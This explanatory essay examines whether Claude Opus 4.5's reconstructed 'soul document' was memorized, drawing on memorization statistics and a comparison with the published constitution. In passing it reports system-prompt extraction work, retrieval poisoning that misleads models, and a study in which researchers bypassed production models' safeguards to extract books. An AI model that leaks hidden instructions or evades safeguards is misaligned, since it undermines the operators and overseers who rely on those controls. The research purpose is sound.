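# Richard Weiss's recovery of Claude's "soul document" as evidence of memorized training text

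## How the text was found and confirmed

Claude is a family of large language models made by Anthropic. In late November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got the newest model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write out a long description of its own character, covering what Anthropic hopes for from it, how it should rank safety against helpfulness, and what kind of entity it is. The description does not appear in the instructions Anthropic publishes for the model. Within days, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it. Staff had nicknamed it the "soul doc", and it is still informally called the "soul document".

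People often coax odd texts out of commercial models but seldom learn whether those texts were in the training data. This case is unusually useful for studying what language models memorize because someone who had worked on the document confirmed that the model was trained on it. But the confirmation was only a few sentences long, and the public could not then read the document itself, only the reconstruction that Weiss assembled from the model's outputs. Knowing that the document existed does not settle how closely the reconstruction matched it.

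### Copying a text and recalling it

A language model processes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a selection rule picks one, and the step repeats with that token added to the text. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model.

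A passage can therefore reach the output in two ways. The easier way is through the system prompt, a text placed before the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behavior. A user who gets the model to repeat its system prompt receives a copy of text in the model's context. The other way is through the weights, which training has adjusted so that, after a suitable opening, each next token of the passage is the likely one. The model can then produce the passage without having a copy of it in its context or stored as a file.

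*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction. A model has memorized a training text when it assigns that text unusually high probability, a sign that the weights encode something about it. Extraction is the narrower case in which someone prompts the model and it outputs the memorized text. A model can encode a text that no prompt reliably brings out. The paper also uses a deliberately extreme example to show why copying text from a prompt isn't evidence of memorization. The researchers told OLMo 2, a model with a public training corpus, to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and it repeated both sets at the same rate. If they had tested only the training passages, a high rate would have looked like memorization.

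If Weiss's text came from an unpublished part of the system prompt, he had found leaked instructions, and the text would not be evidence of memorization.

Memory for a text also comes in degrees. The probability that a model produces a given continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in place:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

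Small chances of error add up over a long text. Weiss's reconstruction is about 14,000 tokens long. If a model assigned a probability of 99.9% to each correct token in a text of that length, its chance of sampling the whole text without an error would be under one in a million. The sensible standard for long texts is therefore near-verbatim reproduction, meaning a word-for-word match with the source apart from small differences.

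*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the standard for a match can matter, even for a short passage. The researchers gave Llama 1 13B, an older model from Meta, a stretch of *The Great Gatsby* and computed the probability that it would continue exactly as the book does. That probability was 0.1431, or about one in seven. Including two other continuations that differ only slightly from the book raises the total to at least 0.3579. One of those two is the output of greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token and so in principle gives the same output every time. A researcher who used greedy decoding and required an exact match would have recorded a failure, although the model has plainly memorized the passage.

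A model can apparently recall a text as long as the 14,000-token reconstruction. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which tested four commercial models on fourteen books, reports recovering two entire novels near-verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. The novels, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, are each several times as long as the reconstruction. Recall on this scale was not typical, however. In most runs, the output followed the book for at least part of the first chapter, then often diverged from it. Unlike Weiss, the researchers had the original texts, so they could prompt the model with a book's real opening and compare the output with the real text.

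### From the release to Weiss's post

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists it as a closed-weights model, so outsiders can send it prompts but cannot inspect its weights. Nothing Anthropic published about its training that day pointed to a document about Claude's character. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report on the model, says it was trained on public web data, licensed and contracted data, data from users who had opted in, and "data generated internally at Anthropic", followed by reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. A character document would fit under the internally generated data.

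Weiss came across the text while extracting Claude 4.5 Opus's system message on the day the model was released, according to his account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025). He was used to Claude models since Claude 4 hallucinating sections at the start of that message. This time, some outputs included a section labeled "soul_overview", which he thought "sounded rather specific". He acknowledged that a regular user would first suspect a hallucination. He regenerated the response ten times, found it almost unchanged, and looked further.

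A section of that sort would have seemed plausible in the system prompt, which already contained text about Claude's character that the model could have copied. On release day, Willison (2025) had quoted a passage from the actual prompt that tells Claude it need not apologize to people who are needlessly rude and that it deserves "respectful engagement".

Weiss had several instances of Claude rebuild the text collectively, and he published the find on the forum LessWrong on 28 November. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, he believed the text was "compressed" into the model's weights, not supplied in a prompt at run time.

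In the words Willison quotes, Weiss describes regenerating one response ten times, with a dropped parenthetical among the results. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* makes the evidence sound more consistent than it was, reporting that he asked for the document ten times and got exactly the same text each time. If a single request had reliably returned the full document, there would have been little reason to assemble it from several instances. Gizmodo also reports that Reddit users got Claude to produce snippets with identical wording, so the evidence did not depend on Weiss alone.

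At this point, the text could still have been in an unpublished prompt, so its absence from the published system prompt is weaker evidence than it looks. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use versions that it doesn't publish. In September 2026, Willison still found unpublished portions, including rules about ending conversations. Claude described those rules as coming from a separate layer added after the core prompt.

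The length of the reconstructed text is some evidence against the hidden-prompt explanation. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, compared the published Opus 4.5 prompt with a later document, and the comparison implies that the prompt can't have been much longer than 3,500 tokens. A hidden block containing the whole reconstruction would have been about four times as long. This doesn't rule out a hidden prompt, and an outsider with access only to the model's outputs had no direct way to do so.

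### What Askell confirmed

Willison had seen Weiss's post but held off writing about it because nobody had confirmed it. His own post is dated 2 December 2025, and he says Askell confirmed the text that afternoon on the social network X.

Askell wrote that the text "is based on a real document" and that Anthropic did train Claude on it, "including in SL". She said that she had been working on it for a while, that it was still changing, and that Anthropic intended to release the full version and more details soon. She wrote that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate" but that most are "pretty faithful to the underlying document". She added that "soul doc" was an affectionate internal name, which Claude had evidently picked up, and would not be the official one.

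SL stands for supervised learning, which trains a model to predict or imitate given text. Reinforcement learning (RL), the usual contrast, scores the outputs a model produces and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Askell's "including" suggests that the document also had a role in other stages. RL is the obvious candidate, but she did not name it.

Askell's statement confirmed the most important point, that the model had not made up the document from nothing, and that the document was used in training. This is far better evidence than Weiss could have produced from outside Anthropic. The statement still settles less than the headlines implied, because her remark about faithfulness is vaguer. She referred to "extractions" in the plural, and by then more than one person had made some. The Decoder reported the remark as a verdict on the version Weiss published, which is a natural reading,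 but Askell did not single out that version. She gave no percentage and did not say which passages were wrong or whether the errors were dropped phrases or whole invented sentences.

Askell also didn't explain how the model was trained on the document. "Trained on it" could mean that the model practiced predicting the document's own words, perhaps many times over. It could also mean that the model learned from conversations that a person or another model had written using the document. Both count as supervised learning, but only the first obviously teaches the wording. The document was changing, and she didn't say which draft Opus 4.5 had learned from. Anthropic did not release the original alongside her statement, so nobody outside the company could check the reconstruction against it. Gizmodo asked Anthropic for comment and had received no response by the time it published. Tangermann's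 *Anthropic's "Soul Overview" for Claude Has Leaked* quotes a separate post in which Askell looked forward to saying "a lot more about this work soon".

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a longer successor document, called Claude's constitution, in full and free for anyone to reuse. The company wrote in *Claude's new constitution* that it uses the constitution at various stages of training and that Claude helps generate training data from it, including data that helps the model "learn and understand the constitution". In February, Askell gave more detail in an interview with two law scholars on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). She said some training is simply about getting the model to have seen the document and know what it contains. She also described supervised learning in which the model reads the full text and thinks through how to act in a relevant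 conversation, and reinforcement learning in which it judges which of several responses accords better with the text.

These accounts also make it much more plausible that Opus 4.5 was trained directly on the document's contents. But they were given afterwards, and they describe the constitution, which is a later text than the one Opus 4.5 learned from. Where the reconstruction and the constitution differ, Anthropic may have revised the document in between, or the model may have reproduced it incorrectly.

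Any given passage of the reconstruction therefore has three possible origins. The model may have fabricated it, which Askell's confirmation rules out for the document as a whole but not for every sentence. The model may have reproduced an accurately memorized copy, perhaps with small errors. Or it may have reproduced a memorized copy that later training had changed, in which case even a perfect extraction would differ from what Anthropic wrote.

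## Does agreement between samples show memory or invention?

Until Askell confirmed the document, the main reason to believe it was real was that Claude kept producing the same text. Researchers often use such agreement to detect made-up answers, reasoning that a model that is guessing will answer differently each time. The test is useful, but a model can repeat the same invention across samples, and it rarely reproduces some memorized texts in full. Weiss's reconstruction method also made the consistency weaker evidence than it appears.

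### Inventions that repeat

In November 2025, a skeptic had good reason to doubt that the text was memorized, because Claude models were known to invent parts of their system prompt. A label like "soul_overview" also suggests what to write, and Claude has had plenty of training in describing itself, so an invented description of its character might come out much the same every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They asked models of various sizes trivia and science questions, then drew 15 random samples for each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A detector based on agreement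 failed to catch the self-consistent errors. On the science questions, with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.88 at telling varying errors from correct answers but only 0.46 for self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is chance.

Rewording a question doesn't always expose a wrong answer. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes two versions of Llama 3 8B that gave wrong answers to the same question about treating a pregnant patient. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, one version changed its answer, but the other kept choosing the same drug, which has known risks in pregnancy. Across 16 models, scores from four detection methods tracked an answer's stability much more closely than its correctness.

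Work on system prompts is closer to Weiss's case. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the prompts of 41 models. They counted an attempt as a success if repeated answers agreed closely enough in meaning, and by that standard they succeeded with all 41. Yet 11 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one in several attempts. In tests where the researchers knew the true prompt, agreement correlated strongly with accuracy, at 0.94. They still caution that, where nobody can check the prompt, their score measures agreement "rather than accuracy". Opus 4.5 itself scored 0.87 for agreement in the main test, but in a controlled test its answers scored only 0.60 for similarity to a known prompt. The two tests used different prompts, so the gap is only suggestive.

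These results show that agreement between samples doesn't prove an answer is true, but they apply imperfectly to the soul document. Most of them concern short answers that agree in meaning, whereas Weiss had long passages that agreed almost word for word. A wrong answer is also not necessarily invented. A model may repeat a myth it learned from its training data, and Tan and colleagues name common misconceptions in that data as a possible cause of self-consistent errors.

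### The regenerations and the matches

In the account that Willison quotes, ten regenerations differed only by a dropped parenthetical, which suggests memory. A model composing freely has many acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and each choice changes what is likely to follow. A habit of self-description could easily explain why the gist stays the same across samples, but it is a much weaker explanation for identical wording over a long passage.

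Academic references offer a rough analogy, since a model without a search tool must either recall them or make them up. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references and repeated each request three times. References that a model gave in only one run matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in two or three runs. Repetition was therefore good evidence of recall, though about one in nine repeated references still had no match. Of all the unmatched references, only 6% bore no detectable resemblance to a real publication. Most were close to real ones, so memory and invention cannot always be clearly separated.

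Agreement between different models was even better evidence. When three or more gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. That check was not available for the soul document, because other companies' models had presumably never seen an unpublished Anthropic text. Their failure to produce it would have been little evidence that Claude had invented it.

Other people's results with Claude were more useful. The matching snippets from Reddit users make a hoax by Weiss very unlikely. How much more they show depends on their length and on how the users got them, which Gizmodo does not report. Anyone who started from a passage Weiss had already published was partly repeating his experiment.

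Weiss reportedly also tried the older Claude Opus 4, which could not reproduce the text. This is evidence against the idea that any Claude model would write the same thing when asked about its character. It is weaker evidence that Opus 4.5 had memorized the text, because stable inventions also tend to differ between models. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error in Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Two Claude models are presumably more alike than that pair, so Opus 4's failure still slightly supports memorization.

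### How Weiss assembled the full text

In *What We Learned When Claude's Soul Document Leaked*, Potkalitsky calls Weiss's method of assembling the document a "consensus approach". Weiss ran several instances of Claude in parallel from the same starting text, each choosing the most probable continuation. When enough of them agreed, he added the new text to the starting text and repeated the process. The process cost him about $70 in credits.

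Comparing samples filters out occasional slips and so helps produce a clean copy, but it is a poor way to find out where the text came from. Greedy decoding should give identical outputs whether the model is recalling a document or making one up, so running it ten times is closer to repeating one calculation than to collecting ten independent pieces of evidence. In practice, small numerical differences between runs can change the output where two continuations are almost equally probable, so disagreement may reveal those places. That helps with quality control, but samples would also agree on text the model had confidently invented.

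Samples can also agree because they share the same starting text. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports an extreme example from systems that fetch documents for a model to read before it answers. When all the fetched text was poisoned with false information, three models from three vendors had an agreement score of 0.96 and were wrong 99% of the time. In Weiss's procedure, each accepted passage became part of what every instance read next, so an invented sentence accepted early could have influenced all the later samples.

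Weiss also kept only the text on which the instances agreed. The finished reconstruction is therefore consistent partly because of his method, and its consistency is not a separate finding.

The ten regenerations came before this work and may be better evidence, depending on how the model chose its tokens. One run dropped a parenthetical, which would not have happened under perfectly greedy decoding. Weiss may have been drawing random samples, in which case the near-perfect agreement is impressive. Or a numerical difference may have changed the choice between tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

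### What random samples would add

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher picks a 500-token passage in advance and draws ten independent random samples from the same opening, using the model's own probabilities. All ten match the passage exactly. If the model produces the passage with probability p, the chance of ten matches is p¹⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives a lower bound on p at the usual 95% confidence level:

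p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a 500-token passage with a probability of 0.74 has a geometric mean of about 0.9994 per token. This means the model assigns a probability close to 1 to almost every token in the passage.

Suppose each token of another 500-token passage is also the model's first choice, but with a probability of only 0.9. The probability of the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³, so random sampling would almost never produce it. Greedy decoding would produce either passage every time. Unlike ten random samples, ten identical greedy outputs therefore can't show whether each token was nearly certain or only moderately preferred.

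Even if only nine of ten samples match exactly, the lower bound on the passage's probability falls to about 0.61, which still requires an average of 0.999 per token. If Weiss's regenerations were random samples of a passage this long, they showed that the model gave its wording a very high probability. However, many services let users reduce the randomness of sampling, which makes agreement more likely. In that case, the bound would apply to the adjusted probabilities rather than the model's own.

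Varying the starting context would also strengthen the evidence. If the same 500 tokens come back after several unrelated openings, a shared opening can't explain the match. The drug example shows that a model can repeat a wrong answer across different contexts, but that answer was one choice from a short list. A model is much less likely to reinvent several hundred tokens in the same order from unrelated starting points.

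Disagreement between samples would not have disproved memory. Cooper and colleagues, whose study included the OLMo 2 repetition test, also measured how strongly Llama 3.1 70B had memorized several books. Depending on the book, a 50-token passage could have a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ and still be more probable than anything in a comparable book the model had not seen. Sampling would almost never produce such a passage, even though the model had memorized it.

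### What a matched comparison requires

A probability means little without a baseline, because a model can also give high probability to text that is merely predictable. Cooper and colleagues' solution is a matched comparison. The researcher takes a candidate text that may have been in the training data and a set of control texts that were not. The controls should resemble the candidate in source, format and length, and the researcher scores all of them by the same procedure, for example by the probability of each continuation. With N controls, the conformal p-value of a candidate s is:

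p(s) = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If the candidate were another text from outside the training data, it would be equally likely to land at any rank among the N + 1 scores, so it would rarely rank near the top. If there are 99 controls and the candidate outscores them all, the p-value is 1/100. A researcher who claims memorization only when the p-value is 0.01 or below will wrongly flag a non-training text at most 1% of the time, provided the controls are comparable to it.

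Longer matches are much stronger evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Under greedy decoding, it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so ordinary predictability would account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only control passage that matched turned out to have been in the training data. By this standard, a Reddit snippet of a few words would be weak evidence, and a matching paragraph would be much stronger.

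Weiss's candidate soul document was Claude's own output, so ordinary human prose would not have been a fair control. A model writes by choosing probable tokens, so its output scores well on its own probabilities, and almost anything Claude wrote would look memorized next to human prose. Better controls would have been documents of similar length, tone and subject that Claude had certainly invented on request. A researcher could have regenerated each one as Weiss regenerated his text and counted how many were equally stable. The invented prompt sections that Weiss was used to seeing would have been a natural place to start.

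Nineteen such inventions, all less stable than the soul document, would have given a p-value of 0.05. Claude might have borrowed phrases from the real document while inventing these controls, but that would have made them more stable and a positive result harder to get, so a positive result would still have counted.

Agreement between attempts can work well as a test once it is calibrated on known cases. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) trained a separate model to classify extracted prompts as real or not from such agreement, using 16,000 extractions with known answers. Its high-confidence judgments were right more than 90% of the time for most of the models they tested. But those prompts were in the model's context, so the study shows that agreement can identify accurate copying. Nobody outside Anthropic had a comparable set of known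 character documents to calibrate the test for recall from the weights.

A matched comparison also cannot prove that a text was absent from training, because models do not memorize everything they train on. The test limits false claims of memorization, but it can still miss memorized text because a given procedure does not extract all of it. Opus 4 may have failed because it never saw the document, or because it saw an early draft but did not learn it well enough to reproduce it.

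### What the confirmation settled

Even a well-controlled test could not have ruled out the hidden prompt as an explanation. A model copies text from its context extremely consistently, while the controls it invented would vary, so copied text would stand out just as memorized text does. Willison wrote on the forum Hacker News that extracted system prompts are usually accurate because models are good at repeating text they have just seen. He was at first skeptical of the soul document, which was a new kind of extraction, but Weiss's repeated trials and comparisons impressed him.

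Weiss assembled the text using credits for direct access to the model, whereas the system prompts Anthropic publishes are for its apps. This is weak evidence that the model was not copying the text from a system prompt.

Askell's statement ruled out the possibility that Claude had invented the whole text and confirmed that Claude had been trained on it. Sampling could have shown that Claude gave this wording an exceptionally high probability, but only someone who knew about the training could say why.

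## How closely the reconstruction matched the real document

Askell called the extractions "pretty faithful" but gave outsiders no way to check. They could partly check in January 2026, when Anthropic published the constitution, a longer document developed from the one Opus 4.5 learned from. Several passages of the reconstruction match the constitution almost word for word. Most of the passages that critics think the model made up have a likelier explanation.

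### What the constitution confirms

Two Anthropic employees, Zac and Drake, shared the company's announcement of the constitution on LessWrong and wrote that it contains "almost all of the 'soul document' content" but is more than twice as long, with many additions. A commenter on their post said the older content survived "up to a bit of copyediting". Willison put the constitution at over 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times the length of the reconstruction, which is consistent with the employees' description.

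Zac and Drake's remark supports the reconstruction only if "soul document" meant the text Weiss posted. It may have, since the remark accompanies a link to earlier discussion of the leak. In that case, nearly everything in Weiss's text has a counterpart in something Anthropic wrote, and the model invented little. If they meant the internal original, the remark describes how Anthropic revised its own document and is no evidence about Weiss's copy. They also said they weren't heavily involved in writing the constitution.

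Potkalitsky quoted several passages of the reconstruction before the constitution came out. One is a 66-word sentence listing Claude's traits, such as curiosity, warmth and a playful wit. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) contains the same 66 words in the same order. The only changes are an added "We hope that" at the start and commas in place of the semicolons.

Both versions also contain an awkward phrase, "a genuine character that it maintains expressed across its interactions". It reads like an editing slip in which someone changed a verb and left part of the old wording behind. A model inventing a description of itself would be unlikely to make that slip, let alone the same one as Anthropic's writers. Scholars who compare manuscripts treat shared mistakes as evidence of a common source for the same reason. The constitution credits several Claude models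 as contributors, so Claude could in principle have supplied the sentence itself, but a much simpler explanation is that the sentence was in the original document.

A passage about ethics matches nearly as well. In the reconstruction, Claude approaches ethics "empirically rather than dogmatically", which became "nondogmatically" in the constitution. The two versions share 53 words in the rest of the passage and differ there only where "recognizes" became "should recognize".

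In both passages, the reconstruction describes what Claude is like, while the constitution expresses what Anthropic hopes or wants. Anthropic may have made this change when it revised the document, or the original may already have been phrased as a hope, which the model turned into a description because it was recalling a text about itself. The published constitution can't show which happened.

### Why the comparison is indirect

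Zac confirmed in the LessWrong thread that Opus 4.5 was trained on "an earlier iteration" of the constitution. Another commenter noted that Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's two lead authors, joined Anthropic at about the time the model came out. Much of the new material was therefore probably written after the model was trained.

A long passage that appears in both the reconstruction and the constitution was almost certainly in the original. When a passage appears in only one, the model may have made an error or Anthropic may have revised the document later. The comparison can therefore confirm that a passage is authentic, but it can rarely show that one is false, and it provides very little evidence about what the reconstruction left out.

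The original would settle these questions, but Anthropic does not appear to have published it. One reader in the LessWrong thread asked for the Opus 4.5 version to compare it with what the model recalls. Anima, a group interested in the welfare of AI models, runs a public archive of changes to the constitution, but it collects revisions as Anthropic publishes them, so it can't include the earlier text unless Anthropic releases it.

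### The disputed passages

In a separate LessWrong discussion, one user argued that the reconstruction contains real errors, including repeated segments and an example about erotic content. Another user added the mentions of revenue to the list. Both suspected that the model had false memories of the document, which the first user attributed to reinforcement learning. In each case, Weiss may instead have introduced the error when he assembled the text, or the wording may have been in the original and later removed by Anthropic.

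The repetition is the easiest to explain. According to the first user, the text repeats some segments verbatim before it continues, which an original document would be unlikely to do. Language models often fall into loops when they always choose the most probable next token, as Weiss had them do. He also fed accepted text back to the model, so a loop could become a permanent part of the reconstruction. *Extracting books from production language models* describes a similar fault in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reproduced 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby* but also produced extensive repeats. These fill pages 114 to 132 of the researchers' comparison with the book. An internal draft might have contained duplicated paragraphs too, but the repeats more likely arose during the reconstruction. They make the text longer without adding false content.

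The charge about the erotic example is more serious because it concerns content the original supposedly lacked. The reconstruction reportedly gives erotic content as its first example of what an operator (a business that builds a product on Claude) can enable for its users. The critic argued that Anthropic would not have written this, because its terms of service prohibited such content, and that the published constitution has no such example.

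The claim about the constitution is at least overstated. Askell and colleagues give "generating explicit content" as an example of a behavior that is off by default, and they allow operators and users to adjust defaults within Anthropic's policies. "Explicit" could include violence, but it usually means sexual. Their separate list of behaviors that operators can turn on begins with detailed explanations of solvent trap kits, which are sold for cleaning firearms, and doesn't include erotic content. Anthropic may have dropped erotic content from that list and kept the brief mention of explicit content elsewhere.

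The argument from the terms of service is stronger. As the critic told another user, Anthropic had little reason to encourage the model to do something it forbade customers to request. But an internal draft can easily conflict with a company's published policies. The critic also reported that Opus 4.5 refuses to write explicit erotic content unless a project's instructions authorize the user to ask for it, as the reconstruction implies. A real instruction in training would explain this, but so would a false memory that influenced the model's behavior, or a general tendency to trust operators. Faulty assembly is unlikely to explain the example in the reconstruction, since loops repeat old text rather than add new examples. The constitution contains a similar example, so later editing seems somewhat more likely than a false memory.

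The case about revenue is easier to check. Potkalitsky counted six uses of the word in the reconstruction and quoted three. The user who raised the issue noted that the mentions are absent from the constitution. This user suggested that the model had drawn on its knowledge of commercial AI, or on the science-fiction cliché of an AI that makes money for "The Company". But all three quoted passages have close counterparts in the constitution:

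| Subject | Reconstruction | Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's role in the business | "core to the source of almost all of Anthropic's revenue" | "central to Anthropic's commercial success" |
| Why Claude should be helpful | "generating the revenue it needs to pursue its mission" | "to operate as a company and pursue its mission" |
| Indirect costs of unhelpful answers | "jeopardizing Anthropic's revenue and reputation" | "jeopardizing Anthropic's reputation" |

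The model clearly didn't invent the commercial theme. The first two passages make the same point as the published text in blunter language, and the third differs by one item. You would expect this if Anthropic had softened an internal document before publishing it. A false memory could produce the same pattern if the model generally tended to replace milder terms with "revenue", but the model would have had to do this in several places while getting the surrounding argument right.

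A remark by Dave Orr, who works at Anthropic, is also evidence against the idea that the model made up the revenue passages. Potkalitsky reports that Orr commented on LessWrong that training documents contain things the model's current situation makes necessary, and that a given instruction might be "the one that happened to work well" alongside everything else. Orr was explaining why such lines might be in a training document. If he thought the model had made them up, he would more naturally have said so. However, this evidence is secondhand, and the word "revenue" comes from Potkalitsky's summary, not from the quoted remarks. Orr may have been speaking about training documents in general without checking these lines. Even so, later editing is the best explanation for the revenue passages.

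Potkalitsky also quotes a line about not giving "detailed methods for self-harm or suicide" to someone at risk. The corresponding list in the constitution has no such item, yet the line was not among the critics' examples, presumably because it is what one would expect Anthropic to write. If the model invented anything equally unsurprising, readers would probably have missed it.

### Measuring fidelity against an original

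Anyone with the original could measure the reconstruction's accuracy directly. *Extracting books from production language models* shows how to do this for long texts. The researchers tested four production models on thirteen books, plus a novel published too recently to have been in the training data. They gave each model a short opening from a book and had it continue the text in stages. Two of the models did this only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. They then compared each output with the real book.

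An exact match is too strict a standard for a whole book, but counting every shared word would be too lenient, since any two English texts share many short phrases. The researchers' measure, near-verbatim recall, avoids both problems by counting only long matching passages:

1. A program finds the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then searches the text on either side of it in the same way. This produces a series of matching blocks in the same order as in the book.
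2. It joins neighboring blocks separated by no more than two words in either text, provided the two gaps differ in length by at most one word. It discards any block with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. It joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, provided the gaps differ by at most three, and discards any block with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. It adds up the matching words in the blocks that remain and divides the total by the length of the book.

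If the total is m, then:

near-verbatim recall = m / number of words in the original

In the ethics passage, the program would join the two matching runs into one 53-word block, because "recognizes" and "should recognize" leave gaps of only one and two words. The block would survive the second step, but it would count toward the total only if the neighboring text also matched closely enough to bring it to 100 words. The measure therefore tends to underestimate how much a model has recalled. It also misses passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order.

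Near-verbatim recall of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. Claude also exceeded 94% on three other books. But in most experiments with the eleven books still in copyright, recall was 10% or less, even though the researchers mainly reported the best run for each model and book. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. Claude's longest near-verbatim block, from *The Hobbit*, was 8,835 words long. Weiss's whole reconstruction is about 10,600 words long, by the paper's rule of thumb that 50 tokens are about 38 words.

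Recall has an important limitation for judging the soul document, because it measures only how much of the original came back. Suppose an original has 10,000 words, a reconstruction has 11,000, and the program finds 9,200 matching words:

- Recall is 9,200 / 10,000 = 92%.
- The reconstruction lacks matches for 10,000 − 9,200 = 800 words of the original.
- It contains 11,000 − 9,200 = 1,800 words with no match in the original, which is 1,800 / 11,000, or about 16% of its length.

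Recall was 92%, but about a sixth of the output was unsupported, which recall does not measure. If the model had added another 5,000 invented words, recall would still be 92%, but the unsupported share would rise to about 43%. The researchers therefore also counted the missing and additional words in each output.

Additional words may be repeated passages, as in the *Gatsby* output, or correct passages that were too short or out of order to count as matches. But the researchers found that the additional text often imitated the book, reusing its characters, themes and plot. With *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 completed the opening well enough for the test to continue, then produced a plausible version of the scene, but its near-verbatim recall was zero. A reader without the book could easily have taken this version for the real text. For the same reason, the consistent style of Weiss's reconstruction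 is not good evidence that every passage is genuine.

Even the additional-word count would not show how much an error matters. If the disputed lines about revenue and erotic content came to 200 words and the model had invented them all, they would make up only about 2% of the reconstruction. A single changed word can also alter a policy. In the reconstruction, unhelpful responses "always" have direct and indirect costs, while in the constitution they "often" do. This would count as one unmatched word, although it noticeably changes the advice to Claude about when to refuse.

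## What the recall shows about training on character documents

Opus 4.5 reproduced at least some of the document's sentences exactly, including their editing slips. This is useful evidence about how Anthropic trained it, since different ways of training on a document should produce different kinds of recall. It is much weaker evidence that the model follows the document. In recent experiments, some models could recite rules they had stopped following, and others behaved in line with principles they had never read.

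### Routes into the weights

The most direct route is to train the model to predict the document itself. For a text with tokens y₁ … yₙ, supervised learning adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

loss = −[log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

The sum in brackets is the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so reducing the loss raises that probability, which extraction depends on. With enough repetition, the model should recall the text word for word.

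A developer can also train a model on synthetic material, such as model-written essays, stories and conversations about the document. This material expresses each idea in many different wordings, so the trained model should learn to paraphrase the document accurately. It should recall exact wording only where the material quotes the original, and it would have little opportunity to learn the order of the passages.

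In reinforcement learning, the judge that scores the answers needs the document, but the model being trained may never see it. If it never does, it should learn to behave in ways that fit the document without memorizing the text.

Anthropic has confirmed all three kinds of training in some form, but has been less clear about what it did with Opus 4.5. Askell's phrase "including in SL" could refer to the document itself or to synthetic material. The synthetic data that Anthropic listed in January 2026 includes material that teaches Claude the constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses.

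The fullest account is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment research blog. It describes training Claude on synthetic documents about the constitution, then on conversations that demonstrate good responses to difficult questions, and then with RL in varied settings. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues write that they applied these techniques to every production model from Opus 4.5 onward, so Opus 4.5's training very probably included synthetic documents.

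Opus 4.5's recall suggests that it was trained to predict the original text, though none of these statements explicitly confirms this. Synthetic documents could have quoted the 66-word sentence about Claude's traits, including its mistake. But scattered quotations would be a poor way to teach a model more than 10,000 words in order, though outsiders can't check the order against the original. The complete text most likely appeared in training many times.

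Opus 4.5 may have been trained on the soul document only within examples like those Askell later described, in which the full text is in the model's context. These examples would have taught the wording directly only if the loss included the document's tokens, and developers often compute the loss on the response alone.

### Recall of later training data in open models

Most research on memorization concerns books and web pages, which models see in the first and largest stage of training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues looked for memorized data from the later stages, using models whose training data is public. They gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn, let it continue, and searched its 939,000 supervised training examples for the closest match to each output.

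How much memorization they found depended heavily on how they measured it. When they compared characters and required a similarity of 0.9, almost none of 100,000 outputs counted as memorized. They found far more with an embedding model, which scores how similar two texts are in meaning. They estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of what the model can reproduce. One output repeated a training problem with the same correct answer but different wrong options. Its similarity to the original was 0.70 by characters and 0.986 by meaning.

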